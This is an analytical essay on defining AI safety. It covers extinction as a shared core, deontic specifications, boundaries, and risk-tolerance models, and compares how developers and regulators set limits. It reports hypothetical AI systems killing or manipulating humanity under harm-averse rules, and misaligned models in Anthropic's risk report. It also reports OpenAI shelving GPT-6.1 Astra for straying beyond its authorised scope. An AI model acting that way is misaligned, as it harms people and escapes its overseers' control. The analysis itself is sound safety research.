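People may disagree about whether an AI agent should burn extra fuel to spare an animal, but nearly all of them will agree that it shouldn't kill everyone on Earth. This suggests a reply to the argument that safety depends on contestable choices. Because human extinction is on almost any reasonable list of losses, people could define safety as avoiding extinction and a few similar outcomes, without choosing between rival lists.

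Aleksi Maunu gave a version of this reply in a comment on Soares's *What does it mean for an AGI to be 'safe'?* (2022), a forum post about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people. Maunu wrote that preventing harm from AI makes sense on many moral views, but people disagree about what it would mean for the long-run future to go well. He thought they would have time to argue about that once the danger was lower.

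A definition built on a shared core can show that a system is unsafe. An AI system that is certain to cause extinction fails whether or not the list of things to protect also includes privacy or manual skill. But passing doesn't show that a system is safe by a longer list, since the school's AI tutor passes easily even though it mocks struggling pupils.

The core also has to stay small. Rob Bensinger, another commenter, wanted "existential risk" to cover anything that makes the future go far worse than it could have. That broader definition would bring back the dispute over humanity's potential.

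### Safety without a moral theory

In *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* (2024), William D'Alessandro calls an AI system safe if its behaviour doesn't unduly harm or endanger humans, and perhaps other sentient beings. He argues that safety is conceptually independent of *moral alignment*, which means largely following rules with a good claim to be called moral. An abusive, dishonest chatbot that can talk only to a few thick-skinned researchers is safe but not moral. A system that follows a moral theory perfectly may be unsafe, for instance if the theory requires sacrificing many test subjects for a greater total of happiness.

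If D'Alessandro is right, people can agree that a system is safe without agreeing on an ethical theory. But they still have to agree on what "unduly" means. He includes the word because almost any action might harm somebody, and because a system that picks the least harmful of several bad options can still be safe. He leaves it to engineers, regulators and ethicists to decide which harms are undue, and concentrates on extreme ones such as extinction. A system "nontrivially likely" to cause those, he writes, should count as unsafe on anyone's view. That is plausible, but "nontrivially" stands in for a judgment about how much risk is tolerable.

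A critic might say that if an AI system follows the true morality, any harm it causes is justified, so nobody should call it unsafe. D'Alessandro's best answer is that people couldn't be sure the system was following the true morality. They would have to trust that they had picked the right rules, that training had instilled them, that the system applied them correctly, and that its shortcuts were accurate where it couldn't apply them directly. Someone who is 90% confident of each, and treats the four as independent, should be only about 66% confident of them all. If such a system proposed to end humanity, doubting the system would be at least as reasonable as doubting one's own objection. Extinction is also irreversible, unlike most safety measures.

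### Harm-averse rules that allow extinction

D'Alessandro also asks whether an AI system would be safe if it followed *deontology*, a family of moral theories built on duties and prohibitions instead of the total good. Many deontologists hold that the reasons against harming someone are much stronger than the reasons for giving her a similar benefit. This principle seems cautious, but it leads to an argument against having children:

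1. Having a child creates a person who will feel both pain and pleasure.
2. Causing pain is a way of harming, and causing pleasure is a way of benefiting.
3. A harmful act is wrong unless its benefits are dramatically greater than its harms.
4. The benefits of a typical life are not dramatically greater than its harms.
5. So having children is wrong.

An AI system that accepted this might only refuse to help with fertility treatment. But it might also expect people to use it one day to settle the galaxy, which would mean helping to create about 10²³ new people who would all suffer a little. If it wanted to minimise its own future wrongs, it could see killing or disabling the roughly 10 billion people alive now as the lesser wrong. A system that refused to kill might instead persuade a small group of leaders to end human reproduction.

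D'Alessandro finds a different problem with theories on which deaths should not be added up. Some philosophers who hold such views would decide whom to save by a lottery weighted by the number of people on each side. In a choice between losing half of humanity and losing all of it, that lottery gives extinction a one in three chance.

These cases show that harm-averse rules don't guarantee survival, but not that a rule-following AI system would probably behave this way. The system in these cases acts on whatever its theory implies. As D'Alessandro says, most people who discovered that their favourite theory permitted extinction would count this against the theory.

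Agreement on the core isn't quite universal. The philosopher David Benatar, the best-known defender of the argument about children, concludes that it would be better if humans became extinct. But his argument against having children doesn't justify killing people who already exist, so even someone who agreed with him could accept that an AI system must not kill everyone.

Designers might try to fix this by adding a rule such as "never kill people" that overrides everything else. If the rule forbids every act with any chance of killing someone, the system can hardly do anything. If it forbids only acts above a certain probability of killing someone, it gives no way to choose when every option exceeds that threshold, even if one would kill a thousand people and another would kill everyone. D'Alessandro adds that any such threshold will be arbitrary. He is probably right that no figure is uniquely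 correct, but some are much easier to defend than others, as with speed limits.

### The deontic sufficiency hypothesis

David Dalrymple, an AI researcher who writes as davidad, has tried to describe the core precisely enough for a computer to check. In *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022), an early draft that he has since largely replaced with his plans for a research programme called Safeguarded AI, he proposed the *deontic sufficiency hypothesis*. ("Deontic" means concerned with what is required, permitted or forbidden.) The hypothesis uses three technical terms:

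- A *world-model* is a formal description of how the world works, which predicts what would follow from an action.
- A *trajectory* is one possible course of events in the model, here over a finite time.
- A *feature* is a number computed from a trajectory, such as how many people die by violence.

The hypothesis is that some set of features, simple enough for people to understand, meets two conditions. First, if all the features stay near zero, we can be reasonably confident that *existential safety*, roughly the absence of extinction or a comparable permanent disaster, is highly probable. Second, it is feasible, with high probability, to keep them all at zero using technology within the reach of science.

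In symbols, let τ be a trajectory and *f*₁, …, *f*ₙ the features. Then

P(existential safety | every *f*ᵢ(τ) is near 0) is high,

and some feasible plan makes

P(every *f*ᵢ(τ) is near 0) high.

If both probabilities are at least 99%, the chance of existential safety under that plan is at least 0.99 × 0.99, or about 98%.

The existential safety condition means designers don't have to write down everything people value. The feasibility condition rules out features that would be useless in practice. One such feature is the number of working computers on Earth. Keeping it at zero would probably prevent a disaster caused by AI, but nobody could do that.

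The hypothesis is only that suitable features exist, so whoever builds the system must still choose numbers for "near", "high" and "reasonably confident".

Dalrymple also wants to protect more than survival. He hopes to find a formal property that limits some of the most important bad outcomes and secures a minimum of good ones, such as everyone having enough resources for at least their previous standard of living. This is a protected capacity with a baseline, and someone who had always been poor might object to that baseline.

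A footnote in the draft covers an initial period in which the AI system builds infrastructure on a planetary scale. During that period, Dalrymple would score the system only on the difference its own actions make to the features. Calculating that difference also requires someone to specify what would have happened otherwise, which was a problem for impact measures too.

Dalrymple would use a set of world-models because any single one may be wrong. In an example from a comment under his draft, an AI system must put on a plate two strawberries that are identical down to their cells but not their molecules. Before anyone runs the plan, a proof must show that in *every model in the set* it will probably succeed and have no other large-scale effect. This is closer to judging the composite footbridge by its upper bound than by its best estimate. Choosing the set means choosing how cautious to be,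 because no plan will pass if the set is too wide, and the set may not include anything close to the real world if it is too narrow.

### Boundaries

Dalrymple was optimistic about finding such features largely because of work on *boundaries* by Andrew Critch and Scott Garrabrant, who study the mathematics of agents. A cell has a membrane and a person has skin, and each keeps an inside apart from an outside. Other people normally affect a woman's mind through her senses, and she affects them through what she says and does. Critch's version from 2022 divides the world into her inside *V*, her senses *P*, the parts through which she acts *A*, and everything else *E*. In simplified form, a violation of her boundary is

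infiltration = I(next state of *V*; *E* | *V*, *P*, *A*).

Here *I* measures, in bits, how much an observer who already knew *V*, *P* and *A* would learn about her next inner state from the outside world. If the outside world affects her only through her senses, *I* is zero.

For example, a stranger might toss a coin where a woman can't see it and inject her with a sedative if it lands heads. Nothing in her body or senses reveals the result beforehand, so an observer who knows it gains one bit of information about what will happen inside her. If the stranger only calls out "heads", the news reaches her through her ears and the infiltration is zero.

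This measure doesn't require a theory of what is good for her, which makes it a promising candidate for a shared core. People with very different values can all want others to leave their bodies alone. But lies reach her through her hearing, just as ordinary speech does, so a swindler who talks her out of her savings scores zero. An AI system that persuaded everyone to stop having children might also score zero.

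Cancer is another gap, because it grows inside the body. A system that only prevented boundary violations would have no reason to cure it, and cutting out a tumour without the patient's consent would itself be a violation. Dalrymple has accepted that his approach probably couldn't ensure that people don't die of cancer, though it could protect them from violence and pandemics. This omission is reasonable in a definition of existential safety, because cancer won't wipe out humanity, but a system that is safe by this definition may still let a patient die of a cancer it could have cured.

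Pandemics are a harder case than they first appear because a compulsory vaccine crosses a person's boundary from outside, just as a virus does, and quarantine restricts what people can do. A system that has to stop an outbreak may have to allow some violations to prevent others, and somebody then has to decide how to weigh them. Small violations are also part of ordinary life, since people on a bus breathe in one another's germs, so the tolerance can't be zero unless everyone stays at home.

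Dalrymple once described a "night watchman" AI system that would rate the world by the score of its worst-off citizen. Each citizen's score would fall if her boundaries were violated or her access to natural resources fell short. Somebody would have to decide who the citizens were, and Dalrymple suggested that they might include AI systems. The people on the well-run island could have perfect scores even though they don't govern themselves.

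### World model, specification and verifier

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues organise this kind of work into three parts:

- The *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings.
- The *safety specification* states mathematically which effects are acceptable.
- The *verifier* produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

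The traffic-light proof had the same parts on a small scale. For a more complicated system, the verifier may only be able to show that the chance of violating the specification is below some bound.

This division makes it clearer where each choice belongs. The specification lists the losses, and a probabilistic guarantee also needs a limit on their probability. The verifier can't supply the list or the limit.

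### How long does the list have to be?

One participant in an online discussion of Dalrymple's plan argued that preventing everyone's death is a much easier problem than capturing all human values. He imagined a zoo manual on how not to kill the orangutans, which would probably run to a few hundred pages at most and overlap a good deal with manuals for other primates, including humans.

The comparison makes it plausible that survival has few conditions. People need air, water, food, a narrow range of temperatures and protection from violence and disease. But the manual can be short because a keeper already wants the animals to live and has the common sense to fill in what it leaves out. An AI system that treated the manual as an obstacle to some other goal might find a plan that followed every instruction and still killed the animals. The orangutans also live in an enclosure, so even a perfect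 manual would protect only their survival.

Eliezer Yudkowsky took the opposite view in his essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007). He imagined a machine that resets time until whatever its owner specifies happens. The owner's elderly mother is trapped in a burning building, so he asks the machine to move her as far as possible from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air. The owner could add that she must be alive, but then she might survive with terrible injuries. Yudkowsky concluded that no wish is safe unless it includes a whole system of human values, because the machine may sacrifice anything the wish leaves out.

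His target is a machine that *grants wishes*. It has to produce the outcome somehow, whereas designers can let an AI system refuse a task when no plan meets its safety specification. Here is an invented version of the fire in which the machine prefers whichever permitted plan is fastest:

| Plan | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Explode the gas main | 1 minute | The mother dies |
| Drive a lorry through the wall | 3 minutes | She lives, but a neighbour loses a leg |
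| Send firefighters up a ladder | 10 minutes | Nobody is hurt |

Without any prohibitions, the machine chooses the explosion. If the specification forbids killing, it chooses the lorry. If the specification also forbids serious injury, it chooses the ladder, and if there is no ladder, it refuses. (The mother then stays in the fire, and whether the machine has harmed her depends on the baseline.)

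Refusal therefore weakens Yudkowsky's argument but doesn't defeat it. A machine that does nothing causes none of these disasters, however short its specification. Once it acts, it may still sacrifice whatever the specification omits, as it sacrificed the neighbour's leg. If the specification is only meant to prevent extinction, a lost leg doesn't show that it failed. The disagreement is then about how many rules it takes to close the loopholes. A rule against killing allows a plan that keeps everyone permanently sedated. A rule against infiltration would forbid that plan, but another plan might get round both rules. Dalrymple is betting that a list short enough for people to understand can close the loopholes. Yudkowsky's essay gives a reason to doubt this, but one story about a burning building can't show how long the list must be.

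### A 50% limit

Even if everyone agreed on the list, a safety target would still need to specify how much risk is acceptable. Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, follows him in calling an AGI "safe" if deploying it has no more than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. The British nuclear regulator's draft principles set a limit of 1 in 100,000 per year for accidents that kill 100 or more people. Soares's figure is 50,000 times that limit, for at least ten million times as many deaths, though it covers a single deployment rather than a year.

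Soares doesn't consider even odds of a billion deaths a good final result. He expects that with current methods an AGI would almost certainly kill everyone, so getting the risk below 50% would mean researchers had solved most of the problem. He compares this to a circuit that gives the right answer 51% of the time, which engineers can probably improve a great deal. He also requires the system to be powerful enough to end the period of danger from AI. He points out that people can already build AI systems that won't destroy the world, and that the hard part is making one that is both safe and useful.

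His 50% is therefore closer to a milestone than to a limit on what he would accept, but a regulator who read only the word "safe" could easily mistake it for that limit.

In a comment on the post, David Johnston asked whose probability the 50% was. He also asked whether two such systems, deployed in parallel universes with small random differences, would have only a 25% chance of both causing the disaster. They would if the two outcomes were independent. But if the 50% expressed doubt about whether the design works, both systems would succeed or fail together, and the chance of two disasters would be 50%. Anyone who sets a limit on the probability of extinction has to say which kind of probability they mean.

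### Growth against extinction

The economist Charles Jones asked how much risk of extinction would be worth taking for faster growth. In the simpler model of *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), people use an advanced AI system for *T* years. Consumption grows at a rate *g* of 10% a year, and each year brings a probability δ of 1% that everyone dies. A planner chooses *T* to maximise

e^(−δ*T*) × *u*(*c*₀e^(*gT*)),

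where the first part is the chance that humanity survives, *c*₀ is consumption today, and *u* is how good a year of life is at a given level of consumption. Death counts as zero. The planner should continue as long as

*v*(*c*) < *g*/δ, where *v*(*c*) = *u*(*c*)/(*u*′(*c*) × *c*).

The quantity *v* is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 in the United States, where a year of life is worth around $250,000 and yearly consumption per person is around $40,000. When *g*/δ is 10, the planner should stop once people are rich enough that a year of life is worth ten times their yearly consumption.

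How soon that happens depends on risk aversion, γ, which here measures how fast extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. If γ is 2 or more, well-being approaches a ceiling.

| γ | Growth in consumption | Years of use | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 times | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.57 times | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.27 times | 2.4 | 2% |

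If δ is 2% instead, *g*/δ is 5, which is below 6, so the planner should never switch the system on at any of these values of γ. Jones says he made up both values of δ for illustration.

His second model has a single risk of extinction at the start and allows AI to lengthen lives. The highest risk worth taking for 10% growth is then:

| γ | AI doesn't affect mortality | AI halves mortality |
|---|---|---|
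| 1.01 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Longer lives make such a difference because their value, unlike that of extra consumption, isn't capped. For example, if the same number of people are born each year and successful AI doubles their lifespan, a planner who adds up all the years of life without discounting later ones would accept up to a 50% chance of extinction.

Caring more about the future can raise or lower the limit on acceptable risk. Jones considers an AI system that would deliver unlimited consumption, with γ set to 3. When he discounts future well-being much less than before, the limit is 0.9% if AI doesn't lengthen lives and 91% if it does. Without longer lives, the limit falls to zero as the discounting disappears, because no one-time gain is worth risking an endless future.

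Jones doesn't offer any of these numbers as the right one. He warns that his planner treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of people. Many people think the chance of extinction is much worse, so their limits would be lower.

### Bostrom on when to launch

Nick Bostrom, whose definition of existential risk puts extinction first, has described conditions under which people might accept an even greater chance of it. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only the interests of people who are alive today. On average they have about 40 years left. He assumes that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which would mean living another 1,400 years or so. If launching it has a probability *x* of killing everybody at once, it raises their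 life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any *x* below about 97%. Bostrom compares the launch to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient.

The limit depends heavily on what the surgery offers. If success added only 20 years, the limit would fall to one in three. It also depends on how people value long lives. If 1,400 years is *k* times as good as 40, the limit is 1 − 1/*k*, so someone who thinks it only twice as good should accept no more than a 50% risk. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately, which suggests that they don't value a life in proportion to its length. He allows for this in his more detailed models and finds that it makes longer delays worthwhile without changing his overall conclusion.

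People may also be able to wait while researchers make the system safer. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate now (1/40), *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and *s* the rate at which the risk of disaster falls. Bostrom's formula for the best launch date implies that people should wait until the risk is down to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *s*).

| Yearly fall in the risk of disaster | Launch when the risk reaches |
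|---|---|
| 1% | 69% |
| 10% | 19% |
| 50% | 3.4% |

The people and their values are the same in every row, but faster progress on safety makes it worth waiting for a much lower risk. As Fischhoff and his co-authors would expect, a 60% chance of extinction might be worth taking if the only alternative were never to launch, but not if a few years of research could halve that risk.

The answer also differs between people, because the old and the ill have less time to wait. If we apply the formula to individuals and the risk falls by 10% a year, someone with five years left should want to launch when the risk is 65%, while a child with 80 years left should want to wait until it falls to 10%.

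Bostrom leaves future generations out of this calculation. He notes that, according to his earlier work, counting them could make even very long delays worthwhile if the delays made extinction less likely. He says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, and in the forum version of the paper he advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers.

The calculation covers the interests of existing people, including the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström. In *Full speed ahead*, he reads the paper as an argument for speeding up AI, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he is 65.

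Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He added that selfish actors who value their own survival should be willing to take bigger gambles. Safety techniques might therefore fail to reduce the overall risk, because they could encourage these actors to launch sooner.

### The same core with different limits

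These writers all treat mass death or extinction as a terrible outcome, yet the highest probability they could accept varies enormously:

| Source and assumptions | Highest probability |
|---|---|
| Jones: unlimited consumption, γ = 3, little discounting, no longer lives | 0.9% |
| Jones: 10% growth, γ = 3, no longer lives | 1.9% |
| Jones: 10% growth, γ = 1.01, no longer lives | 35% |
| Soares: more than a billion deaths | 50% |
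| Jones: unlimited consumption, γ = 3, little discounting, mortality halves | 91% |
| Bostrom: launch now or never, counting only people alive today | 97% |

The figures aren't strictly comparable, since Soares's is a milestone and the others come from models that aren't offered as policy recommendations. Some of the spread also comes from factual assumptions, such as whether AI would lengthen lives. But value judgements alone can change the limit greatly. With the facts held fixed, lowering γ from 3 to just above 1 raises Jones's limit from 1.9% to 35%. Removing the discount on the future can lower it to zero.

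People who fully agree that extinction must not happen will also agree about extreme cases, since an AI system with a 99% chance of killing everyone exceeds every limit in the table. They can still disagree about whether to switch on a system with a 10% chance, which exceeds two of the limits and is below the other four.

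## How AI developers and regulators set the limits

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which build some of the most capable AI models, each publish a policy on catastrophic risk. All three companies name the dangers they take most seriously, but none gives a probability of disaster, such as a 10% chance of extinction, above which it would stop.

### From Seoul to company policy

Sixteen AI developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024, as Jackson, Raman and colleagues describe in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026). Each company promised to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable unless the company adequately reduced them, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if it couldn't keep the risks below those thresholds. The commitments let each company choose its own thresholds and define them by what a model can do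 instead of how likely it is to cause harm.

Anthropic had published the first policy of this kind in 2023. In the current edition, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), "catastrophic risk" means the most severe potential harms, such as existential threats or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems. Anthropic recommends stronger safeguards once AI systems can do any of the following:

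- significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons
- stand in for the few hundred experts who could design new weapons of this kind, with consequences at least as bad as those of COVID-19
- carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe substantially and irreversibly more likely
- automate or dramatically speed up research in sensitive fields, including AI itself

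For each danger, Anthropic describes the argument a developer should be able to make. For simpler weapons, the argument is that individuals and small teams "will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm". Anthropic uses the word "significantly" here instead of specifying how much added risk is acceptable.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework have a similar design. The table uses their editions of April and September 2025.

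| Policy | Dangers listed | What triggers stronger safeguards | Risk that may remain | Probability of harm stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI, automated research | Four capability or usage thresholds | Anthropic must explain whether benefits justify it | None |
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | "High" or "Critical" capability | Safeguards must sufficiently minimise it | None |
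| Google DeepMind | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research, loss of control | "Critical capability levels" | Safeguards must make it manageable | None |

The lists differ in ways that could change whether a model is judged safe. Anthropic has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, and only Google DeepMind lists manipulation. OpenAI defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, sets its threshold for catastrophic harm at more than 50 people or $1 billion. An attack that killed 200 people would therefore count as catastrophic under California's law but would not meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

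None of the three policies would cover the school's AI tutor that gives dialect speakers easier work. Anthropic addresses some lesser harms in other documents and doesn't present its policy as complete. By contrast, the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), written mainly by researchers in Beijing, lists slow damage to employment and education alongside catastrophe. It recommends setting capability thresholds in advance for widespread and irreversible harms and monitoring gradual ones over the long term.

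### Why a capability threshold isn't a risk tolerance

A *capability threshold* is a level of model ability at which a developer commits to stronger safeguards. Like a risk tolerance, it is a line that a model can cross, but it is defined by the model's ability rather than by how much risk is acceptable.

Take a model that can help an amateur make a deadly pathogen. Each year ten people try to use it for this, the safeguards stop 99% of them, and 1 in 100 of those who get through causes an outbreak. The expected number of outbreaks is

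10 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.001 per year,

or one every 1,000 years on average. If the safeguards stop only 90% of attempts, it is one every 100 years. The model's ability is the same in both cases, so it is over the same threshold, but the risk is ten times greater. The risk also grows tenfold if a hundred people try instead of ten, even though nobody has changed the model.

A limit on risk would determine which of these figures is acceptable. If the limit were one outbreak every 10,000 years, the safeguards would have to stop 99.9% of attempts. Without a limit, the developer knows it needs strong safeguards but not how strong they must be.

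American aviation rules, like the British nuclear limits, cap the probability of harm. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance per flight hour of a failure that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely. AI developers mostly use capability as a stand-in for risk, which leaves out factors such as the number of would-be attackers. Ziosi and colleagues add that safeguards become harder to justify when nobody has tied them to a particular accident or attack.

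Developers have a practical reason for basing limits on capabilities. They can test what a model knows about pathogens before anyone is harmed, but they can't test how many people will want to misuse it next year. A capability threshold is useful as a warning, even though it doesn't measure how much harm people would accept.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares the policies of 12 companies with risk management in aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries. It scores each policy on 65 weighted criteria, which cover how a company finds, analyses and reduces risks and divides responsibility for them. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

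The overall scores are only a rough guide. The researchers work at SaferAI, whose staff had helped write the standard they applied. They scored whether a company had written down a commitment, not whether the commitment was good or the company kept it. They also finished before Anthropic rewrote its policy in 2026. Their finding about risk tolerances is harder to attribute to the choice of standard. Every company scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance, often because its policy used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no way to measure them.

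Stelling and colleagues give two reasons for stating a risk tolerance openly. A company that doesn't state one still accepts some level of risk when it chooses its safeguards, but outsiders can't examine the choice. And if the company later accepts more risk, nobody can see the change.

### How marginal risk moves the limit

A developer can also report its model's marginal risk, which is the risk the model adds relative to a baseline. Ziosi and colleagues list several baselines that AI developers use: human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous models, and competitors' models.

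Two companies might have equally capable models, either of which would raise the yearly chance of a biological attack from 1 in 10,000 to 4 in 10,000. Releasing both would raise it no further, because an attacker needs only one. Each model adds 3 in 10,000 compared with a world without such models, but nothing compared with a world in which the other company's model is already on sale. Both companies can therefore report a marginal risk of zero even though the chance of an attack has quadrupled. A thief who steals Bob's golf clubs just before someone else would have could likewise claim to have made Bob no worse off.

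The baseline can also rise with each release. Suppose a rule allows each new model to raise the risk by at most 10% over the models already available. After 20 releases that each use the whole allowance, the risk is 1.1²⁰, or about 6.7 times what it was at the start, and no company has broken the rule. If the rule had always used the original risk as the baseline, the second release would have broken it. Ziosi and colleagues warn of this pattern and note that companies don't share a baseline.

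European transport regulators also compare new systems with existing ones, on the principle that a new system must be at least as good overall. Because this principle allows no increase in risk, the risk can't rise gradually over repeated comparisons.

Marginal risk still matters when a company is deciding whether to release a model. If the competitor's model really is on sale and just as dangerous, withholding the second model prevents no attacks and deprives its users of any good it would do. Releasing it may be the right decision, but that doesn't make the model safe, just as the engineer's good reason for wading into the flooded substation didn't make the substation safe.

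Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 committed the company to act promptly to reduce interim risk "to acceptable levels" if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place immediately, whatever its competitors did. Anthropic dropped that approach in February 2026, arguing that what matters to society is the risk from all developers together. It said that if a careful company stopped while less careful ones carried on, the others would set the pace and it could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models.

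Anthropic now promises to delay its work in only two situations. If it is clearly ahead with a highly capable model, it will wait until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its competitors at that level have such an argument, it will wait until it matches their safeguards. In other cases, it says it would "strongly consider" a pause. OpenAI's 2025 policy also lets the company adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

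Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, complains that Anthropic has abandoned its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop, in a list reproduced in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. GovAI is more sympathetic in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. It thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep promises it won't follow, but worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Anthropic's candour lets outsiders see that the limit now depends on what competitors do, but it doesn't help the people affected by the extra risk.

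Under the new policy, if Anthropic thinks that the industry's risk is high and partly relies on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it has to publish what it knows about competitors and how this influenced the decision. If the comparison with competitors plays a major role, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the directors, must approve the report. Anthropic also has to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms. But it still decides which competitors are relevant and judges how dangerous their models are.

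### Anthropic crosses its threshold for automated research

A company can cross a capability threshold while the risk stays low, as a decision in November 2026 shows. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles and AI is plausibly the cause.

"Doubling" means two years' progress in one year, not twice as much work from each researcher. In Anthropic's example, computing power ordinarily triples in a year and better algorithms add another factor of three, for a ninefold gain. Two such years give 9 × 9 = 81, so doubling the pace would mean an 81-fold gain in one year. In July 2026, Anthropic clarified that the threshold isn't met if AI merely makes up for a slowdown from other causes. The company admits it has found this threshold hard to define precisely.

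METR, an organisation that tests AI models, examined Anthropic's evidence, including unpublished material. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low. But it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, which both METR and Anthropic treat as an early warning.

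Five days after that review, Anthropic told the US securities regulator that it had met the threshold. In the filing, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company based this determination on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, it had published its safety assessment of a new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, in which it judged that the model had not met the threshold but called this judgement uncertain. The two statements are compatible because one concerns a single model and the other the company's research as a whole.

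Crossing the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop. For this stage, the company plans measures such as ambitious security research, logs of all critical work on AI development, and reports reviewed by at least one outside expert. Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, a Romanian news article, likewise describes the determination as a reason for more safeguards, not as evidence that AI can already improve itself without help. Because the threshold isn't a tolerance, crossing it doesn't mean that Anthropic has declared its own research too dangerous.

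### Safety cases

A developer can go further and make a safety case, arguing from evidence that its model is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. According to Stelling and colleagues, developers of advanced AI typically argue that the model can't cause a given harm, that safeguards would prevent it, or that the model is unlikely to attempt it. The first argument gets weaker as models become more capable, so developers will have to rely more on the other two.

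Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) presents its case about misaligned AI as a series of numbered claims. Two of these are that severe, undetected misalignment across all of a model's behaviour is "very unlikely", and that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to mitigate any catastrophic harm from it.

One reader might take these words to mean a 5% chance of misalignment and a 40% chance that the safeguards fail, which multiply to 2%. Another might take them to mean 0.1% and 20%, which multiply to 0.02%, a hundred times lower. (Neither figure allows for the chance that a misaligned model never tries anything catastrophic.) Anthropic (2026) had announced on its policy page in February that these reports would "quantify risk", but a reader who has only these two claims can't tell which figure is closer to what the company believes.

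In September 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring a safety case before frontier training continues. Such a rule would put the burden on the developer to show that continuing is safe. But somebody would still have to decide what "acceptably safe" means, because a safety case can have the same structure whether it argues that the chance of disaster is below 1 in 100 or below 1 in a million.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

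OpenAI had planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October 2026. It shelved the release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, Reuters reported in September, citing the Wall Street Journal.

That standard concerns the model's behavior, whereas OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" levels concern a model's capabilities. How capable a model is doesn't determine whether it will keep exceeding its instructions. The shelving shows that a developer may hold a model back for a reason that capability thresholds don't cover.

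To apply the standard, OpenAI had to make the same two choices as anyone else who calls a system safe. An agent asked to repair one program might open a file in the next folder or break into a stranger's server. The company had to decide whether both count as leaving the authorised scope, and whether one is worse than the other. It also had to decide how often agents could stray before it considered them unsafe. If customers gave such agents a million tasks a day, agents that strayed once in every 10,000 tasks would stray 100 times a day.

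The reported reason, that Astra "did not reliably stay within its scope", settles neither choice. Readers can't tell from it how often Astra strayed, how far, or what rate would have been low enough. A cautious company should hold back a model that fails a test, but outsiders who had only this sentence couldn't check whether OpenAI applied the same limit to its next model.

### What European and Californian law require

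The European Union's AI Act will require companies that sell high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to reduce the risks until the remaining risk from each hazard, and the overall remaining risk, "is judged to be acceptable". The Act sets no numerical limit on acceptable risk, and the company makes the initial judgement.

Companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models can sign an EU code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must set and justify criteria for accepting each major risk. These criteria are measurable tiers based on capabilities, and a company may add risk estimates to them.

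The code also requires a safety margin. Ziosi and colleagues explain that the margin has to allow for models that improve after testing, tests that miss some of what a model can do, and safeguards that people get around. If a company considers a model too dangerous once it can complete half of a set of laboratory tasks, the company might act when the model can complete 40%. But the company proposes both the limit and the size of the margin.

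Companies can express their estimates as percentages and sums in euros, but the code also accepts descriptions such as "moderate" or "unlikely". They must use "state of the art" methods to model risks. Jackson and colleagues point out that the code doesn't define which methods qualify and that experts don't agree on this.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety policy. Stelling and colleagues report that a company can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own policy, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. The fines give companies a reason to keep their promises, but also a reason to make vague ones. A company can break a promise to keep a risk below 1 in 10,000, but if it promises only to take "appropriate" measures, it can nearly always say that it did.

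### Do developers weaken safety by redefining it?

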